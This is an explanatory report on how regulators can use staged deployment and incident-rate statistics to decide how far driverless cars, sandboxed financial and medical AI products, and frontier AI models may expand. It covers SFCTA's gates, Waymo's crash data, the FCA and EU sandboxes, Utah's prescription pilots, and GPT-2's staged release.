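The exercise shows that the framework's bookkeeping works, but SFCTA goes too far in saying that it validates the framework. Omicron's crash rates came from human averages, so the company was always likely to end up near the limits, and the run doesn't show whether the gates would stop a company whose cars were three times as dangerous. The regulator also never sent Omicron back a stage. A more useful test would put hundreds of invented companies through the scheme, some of them unsafe, and count how many of the unsafe ones got through.

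Applying the scheme to real companies would require better local data. San Francisco's transport agency had asked the DMV to require mileage reports by county and large city, and complained that the revised draft rules of December 2025 left this out (SFMTA, 2025). Without those reports, nobody can calculate a rate for San Francisco alone. The AV Safety Data Act, a bill before Congress, would make companies publish their driverless mileage and incidents such as unplanned stops (SFCTA, 2026).

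It also matters who reports incidents. SFCTA defines an obstruction as an incident that emergency crews report, which would give the regulator a source outside the company. However, its sample form puts obstructions in the company's own report of unplanned stops. SFMTA doubts that companies can judge well when their cars are in the way. It describes cars that drove too close to an emergency scene, after which the company said the cars could not move because the crews were too close to them.

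### What the regulator still decides

When a company exceeds a limit, the regulator decides whether to give it provisional status, return it to an earlier stage, revoke its permit or do none of these. SFCTA wants numerical limits so that companies know what to expect and decisions are consistent, but it also wants the regulator to have discretion to consider context.

The scheme needs the regulator to have discretion because its rates count every collision, whoever caused it, and early on a single collision exceeds the limit. SFCTA gives the example of a crash that was the other party's fault and that no reasonable human driver could have prevented. If the damage was minor, the regulator might do nothing. If someone was seriously hurt, it might impose provisional status. If the company was negligent, or its technology made the situation worse in a way a human driver could have avoided, the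 regulator might restrict or revoke the permit. The 2023 crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian would fit the last description.

Discretion brings back some of the vagueness of California's present standard. Unlike now, though, SFCTA would publish the companies' reports, with limited exceptions for personal information. An outsider could then see that a company had exceeded a limit and ask why its vehicles were still on the road.

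### Licensing a car like a drug

Omicron's running totals cover nine years of driverless service, during which a real company would have replaced its software many times. Hall (2025), in *Public comment on SFCTA CAC item 9*, largely supported the proposal but pointed out that it did not provide for continuous validation, even though the software's behavior may change over time.

The philosophers London and Danks (2018) take this problem more seriously in an earlier proposal, *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that ordinary vehicle standards work only because somebody knows the conditions in which a part has to perform. A driverless car has to recognise its situation for itself, and nobody can list every situation in advance. They think this makes the car more like a new drug, which may work even though nobody knows exactly why it works or when it will fail. They want a regulator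 modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, with the power to keep vehicles off the market, see all the data from their development, and order changes after approval.

The regulator would approve an "ensemble", meaning the hardware and software together with the conditions in which the developer expects them to work. A delivery truck that runs between a few depots is a different ensemble from an identical truck that delivers to any address in a city, so each needs its own evaluation. The first truck also needs a new evaluation if its code changes.

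Each ensemble would go through three phases:

- Early-phase testing takes place in simulation and on closed courses. Developers vary the conditions on purpose to find out where the vehicle fails, and build a model that predicts which surroundings will cause trouble.
- Transitional testing moves to real roads, in ideal conditions at first and then in harder ones. It checks whether the vehicle recognises the situations its developers anticipated, and turns up situations they missed.
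- Confirmatory testing measures how reliable the vehicle is in uncontrolled conditions over an adequate period. Trained engineers supervise it to begin with, and log and examine every intervention.

London and Danks consider it relatively uninformative to say that a vehicle has driven two million miles without an accident, because this leaves out where and in what conditions it drove. SFCTA asks for the same two million miles at its first gate, and since the supervised stage has hardly any limits on place or weather, a company could drive most of them on easy roads. London and Danks suggest that their regulator might start with tolerable accident rates or hours without human intervention, set separately for each context, but they give no numbers and leave the regulator to work them out. The two proposals would fit together fairly well, with the phases determining what kind of miles a company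 must drive and the rates determining whether it did well enough.

Re-evaluating the vehicle after every change would be hard to sustain when its software changes every few weeks, whereas an approved drug stays the same molecule. London and Danks concede that their scheme would probably slow development, but they think this is worth it because failures can kill. They expect political resistance because the expense falls on a few developers while the benefits are spread across the public, and they accept that the industry might capture the regulator. They also admit that confirmatory testing is partly an experiment on other road users, who, unlike patients in a drug trial, never agreed to take part. They answer that some learning has to happen on real roads, and that it is better to have a regulator who can stop it.

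## How much use does it take to measure an incident rate?

SFCTA would admit a company to the first commercial stage after one million driverless miles and to the last after five million. Those distances are long enough to learn a good deal about collision rates and something about injury rates, but almost nothing about death rates.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has incidents independently of one another, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without an incident is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For a small *r* this is almost exactly e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). So if the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without an incident. Statisticians say that *n* miles without an incident put the rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That doesn't mean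 there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*n*, because the calculation ignores any prior knowledge about the fleet.

The formula works for any unit of use, including tasks run by an AI agent, as long as the units are similar enough to share one rate.

If a company drives California's 50,000 test miles without injuring anyone, it can say with 95% confidence only that its injury rate is below about 6,000 per 100 million miles, which is eighty times the human average.

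Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a widely cited RAND Corporation report. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without causing a death.

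The San Francisco limits give these distances:

| Event | Limit per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Property-damage collision | 132 | 2.3 million |
| Injury | 75 | 4 million |
| Death | 1.33 | 225 million |

A company that reached SFCTA's last gate with five million miles and no injuries would therefore have good evidence that it was below the injury limit. But the gate allows three injuries, and a company with three could claim with 95% confidence only that its true rate was below about 155 per 100 million miles, twice the limit. It would need about 10 million miles in total, with no further injuries, to show that its rate was below the limit, which is what passing the gate seems to imply.

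### Failing a safe company

A company that is safe enough to pass can also fail because its record is short. SFCTA's hypothetical company Omicron exceeded the property-damage limit with one collision in 309,000 driverless miles. If another company had half the collision rate the limit allows, or 66 collisions per 100 million miles, it would average 0.2 collisions over that distance. It would have about an 18% chance of having at least one collision and failing.

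For property damage alone, the same arithmetic shows how often the limit would fail a safe company or pass a dangerous one:

| Driverless miles | Collisions allowed | Chance that a company twice as safe as the limit fails | Chance that a company three times as dangerous as the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 309,000 | 0 | 18% | 29% |
| 1 million | 1 | 14% | 9% |
| 2 million | 2 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 5 million | 6 | 5% | Under 0.1% |

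The property-damage gates work fairly well from two million miles onward, if the rate is constant. The death limit hardly works, because a fleet three times as deadly as the limit would still have about an 82% chance of driving five million miles without killing anyone.

Avoiding both kinds of error takes far more driving when a fleet is only slightly better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet whose death rate is 20% lower. After five billion miles, it would have only a 50% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for their hundred cars. The same test takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. The human rate also changes while the fleet is driving. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

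Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the estimates in the billions. He objects that RAND and two companies used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Using an exact method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes, he finds that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China need only millions of miles to show a lower rate than human drivers. This criticism is fair for small counts but doesn't explain most of the gap. Kalra and Paddock's fleet would have about 43 deaths in five billion miles, enough for the normal distribution to work tolerably well, and their estimate of 275 million miles doesn't depend on that distribution. They need billions of miles because they want to detect a 20% improvement. Young also gets 1.9 billion miles for Sweden, where human drivers have so few fatal crashes that a lower rate is hard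 to prove.

### Counting what engineers already know

The 3/*n* bound is the same for a car that has passed years of simulation and track tests as for one that has had no earlier testing. Bayesian inference can include this earlier evidence. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible incident rates, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But with no deaths on record, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can defend a complete set of probabilities for something so rare.

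Researchers at City, University of London and Heriot-Watt University have a method that requires less use, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) describes an assessor who is 90% sure, before any road test, that a car's death rate is at least a hundred times lower than the human one. The assessor also accepts that the rate can't fall below some tiny minimum, since even a perfect self-driving car can have a burst tyre. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability sits just above the human rate, because miles without a death do the least to rule out a rate there. The assessor then starts with odds of 9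 to 1 that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, and needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% sure. About 69 million miles without a death would raise the odds that far, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million miles.

In the favourable case, the driving raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and the engineering evidence has to supply the first 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car safely to a stop, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. But they regard the general problem of justifying a strong enough prior as unsolved. A death during the driving also raises the mileage needed to support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor who started at 90% then needs 3.9 billion miles, while one who started by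 treating all rates as equally likely needs about 1.15 billion.

### How limited use can justify wider use

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, apply conservative Bayesian inference to staged deployment. They calculate how likely the fleet is to get through a limited amount of further driving without a mishap, rather than trying to prove a very low rate for its whole life. They let the fleet drive only as far as that probability stays acceptable, and allow more driving if this goes well.

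The assessor has to supply one number, the prior probability that the self-driving system will never cause a mishap at all. For the rest of the prior, the method assumes the worst, which is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause a mishap soon. These are some of the results for an assessor who wants to be 95% confident of no mishap:

| Further driving, as a multiple of clean driving so far | Prior probability of a zero rate that the assessor needs |
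|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

An assessor who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the incident rate is zero can therefore allow 200,000 more miles after a million miles without an incident. To allow 100 million more, the assessor must have been about 95% sure of a zero rate before the car drove at all, so the million miles contribute almost nothing to the decision.

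A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster, which gives a regulator a reason to control fleet size. If an assessor can allow five times the driving done so far, one clean year justifies five more for a fleet that stays the same size. If a factory keeps adding cars at a steady rate, total mileage grows with the square of time. The fleet then reaches six times its first year's mileage after about 2.45 years, so one clean year justifies only another 1.45. Five clean years at that steady rate would justify another 7.2, but quadrupling production at that point would cut this to 4.5.

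Bishop and colleagues' method assumes that neither the car nor its use changes, and a single mishap destroys all the confidence the fleet has built up. A zero accident rate is a plausible hope for a self-driving truck in a mine, where the surroundings are simple and a simple safety system may cover the hazards. For a car on public roads, they use a low maximum rate instead, and trust the result only for a short test period. In their example, an assessor is 80% sure that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap during the tests. One car can then run for a month, three cars for the next month and nine for the third. By then the fleet has run for 13 car-months without a mishap, which justifies 39 more, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

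A regulator could use this to set the size of SFCTA's stages instead of picking round numbers. But an independent assessor should choose the prior, because the developer has an interest in an optimistic one and other road users could be hurt if it is wrong.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has now driven far enough to put real numbers into some of these formulas. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company takes its crashes from the reports that federal rules oblige it to file, and counts them whoever was at fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Its researchers published this method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic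 Injury Prevention*, most recently in 2025, in a study that compared crash rates by type of crash over 56.7 million miles. The company now applies it to nearly five times that distance:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

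The 95% reduction means about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, because even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a count of three, just under nine crashes, the rate would be about 85% below the benchmark. An earlier analysis of 170 million miles, Waymo (2026), found a similar reduction of 92%.

Figures for single cities are less certain because they cover fewer miles. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles without one. The 3/*n* bound for that distance is 0.35 per million miles, well above the human benchmark of 0.22. Atlanta's record alone therefore doesn't rule out that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries.

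### Which human drivers?

A comparison like this depends on the choice of benchmark, and several are reasonable. Many human crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using an estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

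The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. It is the right comparison for estimating how a city's crashes would change if Waymo's cars replaced average driving, but a low standard for deciding how safe a machine ought to be. SFCTA has suggested using rates for alert drivers instead, but these can't be calculated directly because nobody has good figures for how far alert drivers travel. The nearest substitute Waymo offers is an insurance study over 25 million miles, in which the choice of benchmark made little difference. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent-model cars and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

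Other differences are harder to correct. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage data don't give the time of day, so Waymo can't adjust for it. Its cars also drive empty some of the time, when there are no occupants to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags show a similar reduction.

The choice of benchmark matters most when a regulator uses it as a gate. In San Francisco, Waymo has 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles. The company's own benchmark for the city is 671, so it appears ten times as safe as a human driver. SFCTA's placeholder limit is 75, so the same fleet would barely pass, and it might even fail because SFCTA counts injuries and one crash can injure several people. The benchmarks differ so much partly because SFCTA's is a national average that includes freeways, while Waymo's covers city streets,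 corrects for unreported crashes and counts every vehicle in a collision. A city that adopted SFCTA's number without adjusting it could hold back a fleet with a far lower injury-crash rate than the drivers around it.

Waymo's authorship is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check a fair amount. Anyone can repeat the calculation, because the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage, its benchmark data and a list of the reports it counted. This doesn't verify the mileage, which comes from Waymo and isn't in the federal crash reports.

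Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it includes them with serious injuries. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed, even with no deaths. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known types of fatal crash, but a simulation of past human crashes can't include deaths from mistakes that only a machine would make.

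A regulator also couldn't have used this record to decide whether to allow the cars on public roads, because most of it comes from paid service there. Waymo treats the figures as a check after each release, and relies on its safety case and internal tests beforehand.

### New software and new cities

Waymo's 271 million miles combine every hardware and software release since its driverless service began. The company explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each one. Pooling is reasonable for measuring Waymo's overall effect on road safety, but the pooled record is much weaker evidence about its latest software.

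In March 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, so a new release on every car would cover about 16 million miles in four weeks. If the release caused no serious-injury crashes in that time, the 3/*n* upper bound on its rate would be just below the human benchmark. But it could still be much worse than the software it replaced. A release with five times the old rate of serious-injury crashes would have about a 40% chance of causing none in those four weeks. Using serious-injury crashes alone, it would take more than a year of driving without one to show that the release was as good as the old software, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

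Waymo could detect a faulty release sooner by counting injury crashes of any severity. At its present rate, it would expect about 11 in four weeks, and a release that doubled the rate would raise that to about 21. Waymo could notice the increase within weeks, provided the fault raises minor injuries along with serious ones.

Updates may not always help. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may just make its failure rate go up and down. Zhao and colleagues fitted trend models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found them useful for planning tests, but not for judging safety. If a company shipped an update that made its cars far more dangerous after years of steady improvement, the trend wouldn't show it until the next failure.

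Discarding the old miles after every change would also waste evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cars with new software or new surroundings by adding what the assessor believes about the rates before and after the change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much the old evidence is worth when the same car moves from winter to summer driving in one city. It assumes an assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, and 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000. The aim is to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. On those assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 failure-free summer ones.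 More winter driving soon stops helping, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

That exchange rate applies only to their example, and they leave software changes to later work. It also depends on a move to easier conditions, but companies usually expand into harder ones. How hard a city is for human drivers may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for the car. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's own rate is only about 20% higher in San Francisco. The human benchmark is much lower in Los Angeles than in San Francisco, yet Waymo's rate is, if anything, higher. A regulator who judged Los Angeles the easier city from human crash statistics might have given too much credit to the miles driven in San Francisco.

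Better records would help with both problems. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking when there is no hazard or by not braking when there is one. They show that if the log records only that the monitor failed, even a deliberately cautious assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Their example log records the type of each failure, the software version and the driving conditions. A regulator could ask for mileage and incidents broken down in the same way. It could also require a company to run new software on part of its fleet first, while the rest keeps the old version on the same streets. Both groups would face the same weather and traffic, so the regulator could compare them directly without a human benchmark.

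## What do regulatory sandboxes limit and measure?

A company in a regulatory sandbox usually has a few months and a small group of customers to test its product, while a driverless fleet can cover millions of miles before a regulator has to decide how far it may expand. In Britain's financial sandbox and under the EU's AI Act, no set incident rate determines whether a product can be offered to everyone after the test. Utah comes closer, with a numerical threshold for software that renews prescriptions. But that threshold is based on how often doctors agree with the software, and patients can be harmed even when the two agree.

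Sandboxes can relax rules, limit exposure, or do both. A regulator relaxes a rule by waiving it or promising not to enforce it, and limits exposure by capping customers, time or tasks. California's road permits limit exposure and waive very little. If a state waived a licensing rule for every company and let them all serve anyone, it would be deregulating.

### Britain's financial sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened the world's first regulatory sandbox to applications in June 2016. To enter, a firm must have a product that falls within the FCA's remit, is genuinely innovative, benefits consumers, needs the sandbox's support, and is ready to test. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, an initial check takes two to three weeks, and a review by a panel of senior officials takes another eight to twelve. An accepted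 firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare.

Most start-ups need authorisation, the licence to carry out regulated business. The FCA gives them a restricted authorisation that covers only the agreed test. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) calls this the FCA's most frequently used tool and says the restrictions hold each firm to the volumes in its testing plan. The FCA can also waive rules, give individual guidance, or write a letter promising not to take enforcement action. So the scheme mainly limits exposure, and relaxes rules where a test needs it.

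The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* allow tests to run for three to six months with a strictly limited number of customers. Ordinary consumers keep their right to complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and they can use the national compensation scheme if the firm fails. Sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims, if the law allows it. Every firm also needs an exit plan for closing the test at any point with little harm to participants.

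Case officers add safeguards to suit the product. One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend 95% of its value without interest, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case the houses didn't sell. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds of any money they lost. Another firm fully automated its financial advice, but told customers not to act on a report until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked it.

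Testing normally lasts about six months. The firm then has three months to submit a final report, and if the test succeeded it can apply to have the restrictions removed. The firm has to explain in its testing plan how it will measure success, but the FCA's standards set no maximum rate of complaints or losses.

Its standards also call for enough customers to produce "statistically relevant data" and a test small enough to manage the risk, and these two aims conflict. A few hundred customers may be enough to learn whether people like an app, but they are far too few to measure rare harm. If 300 customers took part and none lost money, the 3/*n* bound would put the rate of losses below 1% with 95% confidence. A firm that then served a million people could still cause losses to nearly 10,000 of them.

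The FCA received 146 applications for its first two six-month rounds. It accepted 50, and 41 of those firms went on to test. Three-quarters of the firms accepted in the first round completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving toward a wider launch. The regulator's other indicators of success include new investment, changes of business model and compliance with its standard safeguards. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers had signed up. The FCA gives no count of complaints or customers who lost money, so its report can't show how safe the tests were.

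### What researchers have measured

In the main empirical study of the scheme, *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues tested whether getting in helped financial start-ups raise capital. The FCA had accepted 118 firms in five rounds, and 56 of them had enough data for the main sample, which ran from 2014 to mid-2019. Because the firms entered at different times, the researchers could compare those already inside with those that would enter later. This partly addresses the selection problem, since the FCA had judged all of them good enough to accept.

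Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 for an average-sized deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. A second comparison matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms outside it of similar age, industry and location, and gave almost the same result.

The direction of the effect is more certain than the 15% estimate. Most firms raise nothing in most quarters, so Cornelli and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the percentage depends partly on whether amounts are measured in dollars or millions of dollars. Other estimation methods supported their conclusion, though, and the change in the chance of raising money doesn't depend on the units.

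Funding rose in the first quarter after a firm entered the sandbox, when a six-month test would still have been running. Investors therefore seem to have responded to the FCA's acceptance of the firm rather than to test results. Cornelli and colleagues interpret acceptance as a stamp of approval, and found larger effects for small, young firms that investors know little about.

They said it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, report that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents. Survival is weak evidence of safety, because a firm can stay in business for years while selling products that harm its customers.

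### The EU's two routes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives companies two ways to try out a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, before it meets all the Act's requirements. Article 57 provides for national sandboxes. Article 60 allows testing in real-world conditions outside them. The text adopted in 2024 treats the two differently:

| | National AI sandbox | Real-world testing outside it |
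|---|---|---|
| Duration | Depends on the project; the authority can extend it | Six months, plus up to six more |
| Consent | The company and the authority agree safeguards | Participants must give informed consent, with an exception for some police uses |
| Suspension | The authority can suspend a test if nothing else reduces the risk enough | The authority can suspend, end or change a test |
| Liability | The company remains liable for damage to others | The company is liable for damage |
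| Incidents | The authority's annual reports must cover them | The company must report serious ones and fix the cause or suspend the test |

The sandbox relaxes enforcement. A company that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act, though people it harms can still sue. The other route relies more on limiting exposure but doesn't cap the number of participants. The authority has to approve the testing plan, but if it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. A test could therefore begin before a short-staffed authority has read the plan.

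Article 60 also requires that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This works well for a recruitment tool, since an employer can put a rejected applicant back on the list. Reversal would be hard to guarantee for an agent that sends messages or changes files on other people's computers.

A company leaves the sandbox with an exit report on what it did and learned. Authorities must count the report in the company's favour when they check whether the system complies with the Act, so a good test can speed up approval. One serious incident can stop a test, but authorities don't use an incident rate to decide whether the system may enter the wider market.

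Setting such a rate would be difficult, because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, warn that methods for assessing risks to these rights are immature, and that hardly anyone has experience testing products against those rights. A regulator can count collisions fairly easily, but before it could count violations of the right to non-discrimination, it would have to decide whether a biased hiring tool counts as one violation or as one for every applicant it rejects.

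The Act originally required each member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but most had made little progress as that deadline approached. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU approved that summer, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office set up its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

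Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a count by the European Parliament's researchers in which only Spain had a sandbox in operation in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. The count is more than a year old, so others may have opened since. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems, which is too few to say much about how often such systems cause harm, even if all of them finished without an incident.

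### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Its best-known agreement is with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow software to do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled it won't intervene.

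The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules, including the one against practising without a licence. Patients keep every legal remedy against Doctronic. Doctronic's software may only renew existing prescriptions, from a list of 192 medications according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. It can't change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

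The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) sets out three phases for the pilot. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after it reaches the pharmacy. In the third, doctors check a random sample. Each later phase lets the software do more without a person, whereas a road permit mostly expands where and when a car may drive.

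Utah has also published numbers for a second company, Legion, which renews psychiatric medication such as antidepressants. Doctors review its first 250 requests in advance, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires the software to agree with them more than 98% of the time. They review the next 1,000 after the fact, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%. After that, they check only a random sample each month.

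These rules allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. If disagreements occur independently and at a steady rate, the chances of passing are:

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first gate | Chance of passing the second gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.1% |

The first gate is weak. Software with twice the disagreement rate the second gate is meant to allow would pass the first almost half the time, though the second would then stop it nearly every time. Legion can generate this much evidence from 1,250 requests because a doctor's review of each one gives a result, while a car can drive a million miles without an injury to count.

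But disagreement is only a leading indicator. A doctor who sees the software's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it, and both may miss the same drug interaction. If all 1,250 patients avoided serious harm, the 3/*n* bound would still allow a serious-harm rate of about 1 in 417. During the second stage, a doctor may spot a mistake only after the patient has started taking the medicine.

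Doctronic's early results show that an agreement rate depends on what counts as agreement. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Legion's thresholds belong to a different regulatory agreement, so the 91% doesn't mean that Doctronic failed a gate. Doctors also thought that 31% of the cases passed to them didn't need a doctor. A company could raise its agreement rate on renewals by passing on even more of the doubtful cases.

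The state does collect reports of harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the software. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", so the record may miss a patient who falls ill and goes to a different clinic.

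### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism is that sandboxes lower the protection people normally have. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. It argued that a refill is an occasion to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without being reassessed may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that the state hadn't consulted it beforehand.

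The state refused to suspend the pilot, replying that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that a doctor was still approving every refill, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if safety benchmarks weren't met. This is a good answer for the first phase, when the software can't send anything to a pharmacy on its own, but a weaker one for the third, when a mistake outside the random sample could go unnoticed. The right to sue helps less here than in finance, because a firm can refund lost money but can't undo an illness.

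Sandboxes also help the firms that get in. The FCA accepted about a third of its first applicants, and those firms received free advice and found it easier to raise money. Cornelli and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* article arguing that this puts firms outside the sandbox at a disadvantage. The FCA can reply that it has limited staff and that novel products need the most help. But if a regulator picks well-prepared firms and watches them closely, their good record is much weaker evidence of what would happen if it opened the market to everyone.

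Outsiders can rarely check that record. The FCA keeps proposals confidential and shares information externally only with the firm's consent or when the law requires it. Firms might otherwise be unwilling to reveal an unfinished product. That is a fair reason to protect their designs, but not to withhold the number of customers, complaints and losses in each test. Utah has published Doctronic's agreement and summaries of its results, and this doesn't seem to have deterred other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic in the state's pilots.

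## What decides who gets a new frontier AI model first?

Utah set a numerical threshold that Legion's software had to reach before doctors would stop checking every prescription. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, use looser criteria. In 2026 they repeatedly gave a new model to a few chosen organisations before releasing it, or a more restricted version, to the public. The first stage lasted from a few days to about two months. Developers usually ended it because they judged their safeguards good enough, and in June and July they also waited for the US government to agree.

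### GPT-2 and structured access

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It published versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI waited between releases so that outsiders could study each version and the company could see how people used it.

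In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, though it admitted that it couldn't see every threat. In a survey by its research partners at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version published in August. The survey was useful for judging whether releasing the full model would add much danger, but it didn't measure how often people misused the model. Anyone could download GPT-2 and run it at home, so OpenAI couldn't measure how much people used it or withdraw a version that proved harmful. OpenAI also didn't fully control the timetable, because two other researchers published their own model of the same size in August, three months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

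*Structured Access* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, describes a way around the first two problems. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through an interface. It can then limit what they do with the model, and stop them from copying or altering it to escape those limits. All the 2026 models discussed here work this way, so their developers can offer different versions to different users, keep records of use, and switch a model off.

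### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

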